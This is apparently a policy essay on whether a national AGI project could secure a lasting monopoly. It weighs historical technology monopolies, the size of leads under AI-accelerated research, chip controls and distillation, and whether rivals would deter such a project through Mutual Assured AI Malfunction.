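On command and control, she finds the analogy partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can release models that might eventually harm millions of people, though later and less directly, through people who misuse them. Still, she thinks the analogy rightly highlights the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. The same concern complicates the case for a national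 AGI project as a means of public control, because a merger would take the decision from several executives and might give it to one president.

Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The original Manhattan Project offered neither because it was a secret wartime race.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that the analogy overstates the success of nuclear control. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their bomb programmes largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads before dismantling them. The four countries that built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted them badly enough to withstand pressure to stop. If the essay is right, the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence that anyone could keep AGI from a determined great power.

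The best reply comes from Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, who reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. It gives them concepts they can adapt, such as deterrence. It also gives them warnings, such as that a rival might see a plan for AI the way the Soviet Union saw the similar Baruch Plan, as an attempt to lock in an American advantage. And because serious people once proposed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear plants, researchers can discuss equally bold ideas for AI. It is also useful to learn that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

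This defends the researchers well, but the officials less well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted to repeat the Manhattan Project, which only makes sense if AGI resembles the bomb in the ways that made the project work. More cautious writers take less from the analogy. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), Rob Maness, a retired colonel and former nuclear war planner, accepts that AI has no equivalent of plutonium and would control chips and the most dangerous uses instead.

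### Four other monopolies

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills at home. An act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and workers who ignored an order to return could lose their property. Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk in 1750, and of tools for cotton and linen in 1774. But workers could memorize the design of a machine. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed at a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed to New York in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, on machines he had rebuilt largely from memory. Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate freely in 1824 and lifted the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

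The US Navy had a private company set up to keep foreigners out of American radio. In 1919 the British Marconi company was negotiating for exclusive rights to a powerful transmitter made by General Electric. The Navy had wanted the government to own radio, but Congress would not agree, so naval officers persuaded General Electric to refuse Marconi and set up an American company. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), founded that October, barred foreigners from its board and limited them to a fifth of its shares. Over the next two years it gained access to the patents of the country's largest electrical companies.

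The Navy helped to create RCA and got an American radio company, but not a world monopoly. In 1921 RCA agreed to share South American traffic with British, French and German firms, which had patents of their own. At home, many small manufacturers ignored RCA's patents when broadcasting became popular. The Justice Department sued in 1930 and broke up the monopoly with a 1932 settlement that forced General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their stakes in RCA.

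American controls on encryption are the closest precedent for trying to contain software. During the Cold War the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s it generally let them export mass-market software only with short keys of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. A French researcher broke such a key in about eight days in 1995. By then a stronger program, Phil Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy, had been circulating abroad for four years. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Because the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters later published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

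Basic research on modern encryption had been public since 1976, so foreign companies could write their own programs. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, and in January 2000 the US government dropped most of its controls on encryption exports. Many systems still included the weak versions made for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use them to break into connections with websites, including American ones.

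Enriched uranium was the longest-lasting American monopoly. From the 1950s until the early 1970s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that power stations in non-communist countries used. It sold cheaply to discourage competitors, kept its enrichment technology secret, and required buyers to accept safeguards and promise not to make bombs. But in 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together, which led to the company Urenco. The Soviet Union began supplying Western Europe in 1973, and France led another group of countries that built its own plant. In July 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders because its plants had no spare capacity, which gave customers another reason to look elsewhere.

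The European project leaked as well. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975, and Pakistan used the technology to make bombs. The last American plant from the monopoly years closed in 2013. In 2023, American power stations were getting about a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia.

### What the cases have in common

Countries shut out rivals longest when those rivals needed expensive factories as well as knowledge. Other countries took more than 15 years to compete in enriched uranium, but Samuel Slater needed little more than a year to copy a spinning machine, and encryption software could cross a border in seconds. AGI depends both on chips, which need factories, and on model weights, which can be copied. An AGI monopoly would therefore probably last longer if it relied mainly on controlling chips rather than on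 secrecy.

Excluded countries also tended to build their own version, particularly if they had once depended on the monopolist. Britain built its own bomb, and European countries developed their own uranium enrichment. Pressure from inside the monopolist's country mattered too. British machine makers and American software companies lobbied for the right to export, and American prosecutors broke up RCA.

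There are only five cases here, including the bomb, and two of them depended partly on the same American enrichment plants. They may also be a biased sample, because people remember the monopolies that someone broke. From the seventh century onwards, Byzantine ships sprayed enemy vessels with a burning liquid called Greek fire. The empire kept the recipe so secret that historians still don't know what it was. Bulgarian forces captured some of the liquid and the equipment in 812 but apparently never managed to use them. Small groups can sometimes keep a secret for centuries, though Greek fire had no commercial market and needed far fewer people than a frontier model does. None of these technologies could do research on its own successor, as AGI might.

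### Does being first matter most?

Britain remained the leading industrial power for decades after Slater copied its machines. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers an explanation in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (reviewed by Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy. His *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which emphasises institutions suited to monopolising innovation in new, fast-growing industries.

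Cotton was Britain's most famous new industry, but Ding told ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands through the slower spread of iron machinery across its economy. He finds a similar pattern later. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by using machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s American officials feared that Japan would dominate the world economy through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan led in parts of both, but American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes much of the difference to education, because a country needs many ordinary engineers to adapt a new technology to each industry.

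If AGI follows this pattern, a closed national project would be a poor way to gain power. It would gather the best researchers in a secure facility and restrict the use of what they made, even though the country would need millions of people to use it. China's "AI+" programme is closer to Ding's advice. But Lawfare also reports his view that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest, so adoption targets may not be enough.

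Ding's cases concern economic growth over several decades, whereas supporters of an AGI monopoly worry about losing a war or a cyber conflict within a few years. Furman thinks wide use will matter more for the economy and the best model more for national security, which helps to reconcile the two views. A government could aim for both by using the strongest model for defence and letting companies sell slightly weaker ones, but it would have to allow the private developers that a monopoly would exclude.

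AGI might also weaken the mechanism Ding describes. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because companies had to find and train people who could use them. If AGI could do most of that work itself, a country with few engineers could adopt it quickly, and so could the country that invented it. Being first might then matter more than it did with iron machinery or electricity.

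## Could the first project to reach AGI keep the other from catching up?

People who think the first state to reach AGI could stay ahead permanently rely on a chain of four claims. First, AI systems take over AI research, which starts an intelligence recursion. Second, progress speeds up because a developer can run many copies of these systems at once. Third, this faster progress turns a lead of a few months into a large lead in ability. Fourth, the leader can then overpower its rival, either in war or by growing so rich that the rival can't compete. That would be a decisive advantage, and it would have to hold even against a state with nuclear weapons.

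Reaching AGI first might not lead to dominance, because any step between the two can fail. The leading project might start recursive self-improvement and still not dominate its rival, for instance because the rival started a few months later.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects improve their AI at the same pace, with one six months behind the other. The leader reaches AGI, uses it for AI research and starts improving ten times as fast. Six months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up. By then the leader is ahead by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace.

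But now the follower has AGI too. If it also speeds up tenfold, it needs only six months to reach the leader's current position. The leader stays ahead by five years of ordinary progress, but that amounts to only six months on the calendar. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use that lead within those six months or keep accelerating.

The result depends heavily on what else happens during the first six months.

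| During the six months | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap at the end, in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 10 times | Ordinary | 5 years |
| The follower's weaker AI gives it half the speed-up | 10 times | 5 times | 3 years |
| A shortage of compute holds the leader back | 2 times | Ordinary | 1 year |
| Both speed up equally | 10 times | 10 times | 6 months |
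| The follower steals the newest weights on the last day | 10 times | Ordinary | Almost none in models |

The follower would probably get some of the speed-up, since its own AI would be only six months less advanced.

Knowledge also leaks gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, does its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. The follower gains more from leaks as the gap widens, which limits how far a leader with a constant speed advantage can pull away. If, for illustration, leaks closed a tenth of the gap each month, a leader improving twice as fast as its follower would never be more than ten months of ordinary progress ahead. At ten times the follower's pace, the limit would be seven and a half years. Leaks would therefore stop a modest speed-up from producing a large lead,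 but they might not stop a dramatic one from doing so.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its Claude models. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and took part in more than 90 percent of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the index, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact number.

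METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR thinks AI help with research probably explains most of the speedup, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not.

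Anthropic staff said the help came mainly from AI assisting people. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So this is not yet recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers.

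A twofold speed-up is still more than many people expected. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent, because labs also need compute for experiments and part of their progress comes from bigger training runs and more data. If METR is right, these limits have mattered less so far than that estimate implies. In the worked example, a twofold speed-up would extend a six-month lead to about a year.

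OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly new models predict a sample of text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

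OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation, so it may not be the start of recursive self-improvement. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, similarly thinks that two years of human research produced results at the same time as a delayed increase in compute. Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, though Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

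Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a broad index of ability and o1 scores 142.5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The METR study of Anthropic is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Could the speed-up feed itself?

A lab that has doubled its pace may not get any faster. To reach the tenfold pace in the example, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out when this would happen in a lab with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

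To stay ahead by automating research, the first project needs two things to improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI does, and the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. If AI learns new tasks but chips produce no more, the lab has to spread the same chips more thinly. The people doing the tasks AI still can't do hold up everything else, even if chips produce more.

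Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is how many times that quantity doubles when total research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above 1. For research per chip, the return is λη/β, where η is how much better AI technology raises the research each chip produces, λ is how much extra effort adds something new instead of duplicating other work, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimated return is 1.07, just above 1, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimated return on AI's share of tasks is further above 1, at 3.45, though its range also extends below 1.

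Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out labs' need for compute for experiments and training, which could slow progress even when both returns are high enough to sustain it. METR saw no serious bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a sudden burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began producing major results after a modest fall in loss.

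### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The article adds about two months to that gap because American labs often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. In hacking skills, the best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

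The gap between American and Chinese models has outlasted predictions that it would close. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in compute. The United States kept that advantage, but Chinese models did not catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that the United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure and still could not turn it into a lasting lead in ability. The American lead has lasted, but at seven months it is much smaller than a tenfold advantage in compute might suggest.

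ChinaTalk estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other data that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, but the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

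China's factories can't close the gap soon either. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make in quantity. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers will provide in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

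American policy could change this faster than Chinese industry could. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A monopoly that relied on chip controls would therefore depend on every later administration keeping them, despite pressure from chipmakers that want to sell.

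### What better algorithms mean for chip controls

Algorithmic progress could make it harder for the first project to keep a rival from catching up. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that it has dominated the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

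China already has machines that could do a training run of 10^26 operations, the size that produced some of the best American models. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so if the chips at Horinger ran at 40 percent of their nominal speed, the site would finish the run in about five weeks. Chip controls therefore can't reliably stop China from training at this scale, though Chinese labs lack some of the methods.

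Chips still matter because labs use them to run the experiments that lead to those methods. Kaplan also wrote that compute may be the most important resource for AI research, and once AI does much of that research, labs will need chips to run the AI researchers too. Chip controls would therefore do more to slow a rival's intelligence recursion than to block a particular model. In May, Anthropic had argued for tighter controls, saying that most gains in ability had historically come from using more compute. This can be true of the past decade even if algorithms have mattered more lately, but Kaplan's figures weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone.

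Waiting also reduces the compute a follower needs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, far more than the threefold annual fall found in earlier research on pretraining. At those rates, a project with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model eight to twelve months later, provided it learned the newer methods. Such a project could then stay about a year behind indefinitely.

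Some stolen methods would be less useful to a rival with few chips than to the project that invented them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms save little or no compute in small training runs and much more in large ones.

The same trend would weaken licensing at home. A government that required permits only for training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's order, would have missed most of the year's Claude models. McCandlish wants to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A monopolist would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

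### How a lead would leak

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only access to the stronger model, which labs sell to customers, so no files need to be stolen. ChinaTalk describes a distillation campaign against Claude that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, which used 151 million exchanges and mainly targeted software engineering. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead.

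Followers can also save time by buying training data a few months after the American labs, for much less money, and by copying techniques that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls all of this drafting, after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind.

American labs now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these steps cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, but the company expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and can then test whether it works. A closed state project that sold nothing could stop distillation almost completely. On ChinaTalk's figures, that might roughly double the American lead.

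Espionage could erase the leader's advantage in models in a day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, but objects that nobody outside the company can check the original schedule. If the delay is real, Anthropic gave up some of its lead to make theft less likely. Stolen methods might be as useful to a thief as stolen weights, since they would help with every later model and take up much less space.

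A follower that stole the leader's weights but had only a sixteenth of its compute could run about a sixteenth as many AI researchers. It would therefore fall behind again as soon as the leader improved its model, and would have to steal repeatedly to keep up. Chip controls would be most valuable for protecting a leader whose secrets had already leaked.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. They remember which experiments failed, which is especially useful to a lab that can't run many of its own. A single secure site with vetted staff would reduce such losses, though the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked despite its guarded sites.

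### Defeating a nuclear-armed state

Even a five-year lead would not be decisive if the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Under subnuclear dominance, the leader could destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberattack or beat its forces with better drones, but the rival's nuclear deterrent would survive. With a strategic monopoly, the leader could also neutralize that deterrent.

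To keep a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating, the leader would have to find and destroy its missile submarines and mobile launchers before they fired, block the orders to fire, or shoot down the missiles. It would have to succeed almost every time. If the rival had 600 warheads and an attack destroyed 99 percent of them, six would be left. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city to do it.

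Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could give its owner this power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also consider it possible, suggesting that AI might find submarines throughout the oceans, locate mobile launchers, or design an effective missile defence. They also argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military inventions, so a leader that failed with one approach could quickly try others.

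A lead in AGI might not let a country disable its rival's nuclear forces, mainly because research is only part of the work. A network of ocean sensors or thousands of interceptors would take factories and time to build, and the rival would probably notice. The rival could then send more submarines to sea or hide its launchers better, which might cost less than finding them. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would need no factories, so it better suits a lead of a few months. But the attacker could not rehearse it against the real system, and a president would have to risk American cities on an AI system's estimate that every launcher was disabled.

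Katzke and Futerman add that the leap in military ability would have to be sudden. If it came gradually, rivals could develop their own systems and keep rough parity, and if they saw it coming, they could sabotage the project first. Recursive self-improvement at ten times the ordinary pace might be sudden enough, but the twofold speed-up METR measured probably isn't.

Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It wants democracies to use that lead to set the rules for AI and to negotiate with China from a strong position. Like Furman, it doesn't expect the race to have a finish line. Its case for a lead doesn't depend on the strongest version of the argument, because one that size would be valuable even if China kept all its nuclear warheads.

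Economic dominance would take longer than a military strike, but a leak of the model's weights would weaken it less, because the country with more chips could run more AI workers. A poorer nuclear power could still refuse the leading country's orders, as the Soviet Union did for four decades after its first bomb test. The first project could become a de facto world government only if it could also disarm such states or persuade them to give in.

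## What would a rival state do about a project that threatened to leave it behind?

A state that expected a rival's AGI to leave it helpless would have a strong reason to act before the AGI existed. It might attack the project, steal from it, try to match it with its own, join other states against it or bargain for a share. Its choice would depend on how far behind it expected to fall and whether it could trust the leader's promises.

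### Why promises may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments ever fight, since war does both sides so much harm that there should almost always be a settlement they would both prefer. He gave two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. Each side may know things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. And a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honour today's settlement once it is able to win a better one, so its rival may choose to fight before that happens. Political scientists call this second reason the commitment problem. Fearon thought it explained preventive war better than rising power alone did.

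Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each, and both would do better to split the prize evenly and take 50. But one of them is about to build AGI, which will cut its rival's chance of winning to 10 percent. The leader could then expect 80 from a war (90 minus the 10 lost in fighting), so it would not settle for less, and the rival could get at most 20. The leader would promise its rival 50 to avoid a war now, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it had AGI, so the rival does better by fighting now for 40.

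The rival prefers to fight when the expected shift in power is worth more than the total cost of war to both sides, or V(p − q) > c + d. V is the value of the prize, p and q are the rival's chances of winning now and later, and c and d are the two sides' costs. In this example, the shift is worth 40 and war costs 20 in total, so the rival prefers to fight. With the other number unchanged, it would prefer to wait if the shift were worth less than 20 or if war cost more than 40.

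| Change to the example | Value of fighting now | Best the rival can expect by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 20 |
| Only a 50 percent chance that the leader gets its advantage | 40 | 40 |
| The rival catches up enough to keep a 35 percent chance of winning | 40 | 45 |
| War costs each side 25 | 25 | 35 |

When both sides would lose less from an attack, a smaller shift in power could prompt it. If each side lost only 2 from sabotage, a shift worth more than 4 could make sabotage attractive. Unlike the war in the example, however, sabotage would not settle who gets the prize.

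The example also assumes that only the later settlement counts. If the prize paid out once before AGI and once after, the leader could hand over the whole first payment. The rival would then have 100 even if it got nothing afterwards, which is more than the 90 it could expect from a war over both payments. No government would give up that much, but this is why chips or technology delivered now would reassure a rival more than a promise to share later.

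Two states can't both have an AGI monopoly, but they could share its benefits if the loser trusted the winner to keep sharing. Some scholars have blamed wars on prizes that can't be divided, as an AGI monopoly might seem to be, but Powell (2006) showed that these cases are commitment problems too.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift the odds as far as the example supposes. In his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a nuclear-armed state would have many ways to keep its deterrent. It could choose its moves at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle a small weapon into the attacker's territory. He also thinks the more extreme forecasts undermine the case for racing to build AGI. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, the sensible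 policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

The rival's leaders might not agree with him. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. They could go to war for fear of a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

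*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would not allow an AGI monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. China could watch such a facility by satellite and attack it. It would have good reason to, because its survival would be at risk if the United States lost control of the AI, and it would have to do what the United States wanted otherwise. The paper predicts that extreme escalation would typically follow. Even a project that outpaced China and kept control of its AI, but never produced a superweapon, would have alarmed Beijing for little gain.

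From this they derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a kind of deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage it. The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. Spying on the project.
2. Covert sabotage.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

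The authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that the project could not protect itself at a reasonable price. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, much as nuclear deterrence followed from the existence of nuclear arsenals, but says governments should maintain it. The paper recommends that rivals tell each other what would provoke each step on the escalation ladder and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The paper also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United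 States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The standoff is meant to last only until states can verify what their rivals are building.

The evidence that threats of sabotage already restrain AI projects is weak. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for the same policy, says only that MAIM is expected to become the default. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asked why states weren't already making such threats, apart from imposing export controls. American labs have since automated much more of their research and published figures about it. If they feared sabotage, they would probably have been less open. Rivals may not yet regard today's models as dangerous enough, in which case the theory could still become true later.

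### Could a rival tell when to act?

A state that wanted to enforce MAIM would have to know how close its rival was to a breakthrough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that it might not know. Better algorithms are harder to see than data centres and chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American equivalents. Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many sites and to advance in sudden spurts.

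He worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or that they might miss a powerful new model design. Each government would also know that the other might strike by mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first. Spying could make things worse, since an agent checking on a project looks much like one stealing from it.

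Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They expect governments to spy on rival labs and prepare cyberattacks in any case, and argue that clear warnings and inspections would at least make an attack less likely to come as a surprise. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But inspections would help most, and Abecassis points out that the plan for getting them is circular. A state would demand inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, yet without inspections it couldn't tell which projects were dangerous. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that would be closer to blackmail.

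In the opening chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness might make the race safer, but a closed state project would leave rivals facing a faster race without it.

Even a well-informed rival would have to decide which step was serious enough to act on. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI improves by small steps, so a state could keep going without ever taking one that seemed worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

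Hendrycks and his colleagues propose a red line at intelligence recursion, when AI does AI research without people. But automation arrives gradually. A rival that watched Claude's share of Anthropic's research climb to 26 percent would have to choose whether to act then, at 60 percent or at some other point, without knowing how quickly the rest would be automated. A project can also cross the line by accident, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

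Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney argues that Russian aircraft would probably be bolder near NATO territory if Russia knew that nobody would ever shoot. These are fair examples of useful ambiguity, but attacking a power grid is a deliberate decision by a government, while a lab can drift into automated research through hundreds of ordinary product decisions.

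### Would there be time?

Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice it and react. Hendrycks and Khoja describe his worry as a recursion that takes days to weeks, but they say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

At the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, a rival would have months to respond, but it would also have less reason to attack because it would be falling behind only slowly. Delaney describes the same trade-off in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If AI improves too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. MAIM works best somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether AI will progress at that speed.

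Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at the concentration of many chips in one place. Either would be easier for inspectors to check than what an AI system was doing. But the rule would also stop a lot of harmless AI, so states would have to give up much more to obey it.

### What sabotage would achieve

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that halted its project would bear "essentially the same costs" as one whose project a rival had destroyed. A government that would lose its project either way may as well try to finish it and hope that the sabotage fails.

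The costs are not quite equal, because a state that loses its project halfway has already spent money on it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats could be useful even against a government that refused to stop. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if it knew those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored a series of small attacks and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

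Sabotage probably could not stop a project altogether, because developers can go back to a saved copy of a model and rebuild damaged facilities. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He reports that in exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other, but he had never seen them halt AI development. Such games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well sabotage works.

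If China's goal were to stay in the race, delaying the American project might be enough. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a six-month setback to the American labs would remove most of their lead. But China would have to keep its own work going in the meantime, and the United States could delay that work in return.

The greatest risk is that the attacks would escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. A Chinese leader might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war, and the United States, knowing this, might not believe the threat of sabotage. The RAND researchers doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror"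 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and that a rival that disrupted the project would be defending itself. This may be a reasonable moral argument, but it would not stop the American government from retaliating. They also reply, more practically, that rivals would start with small, quiet attacks, which would leave time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, but neither did.

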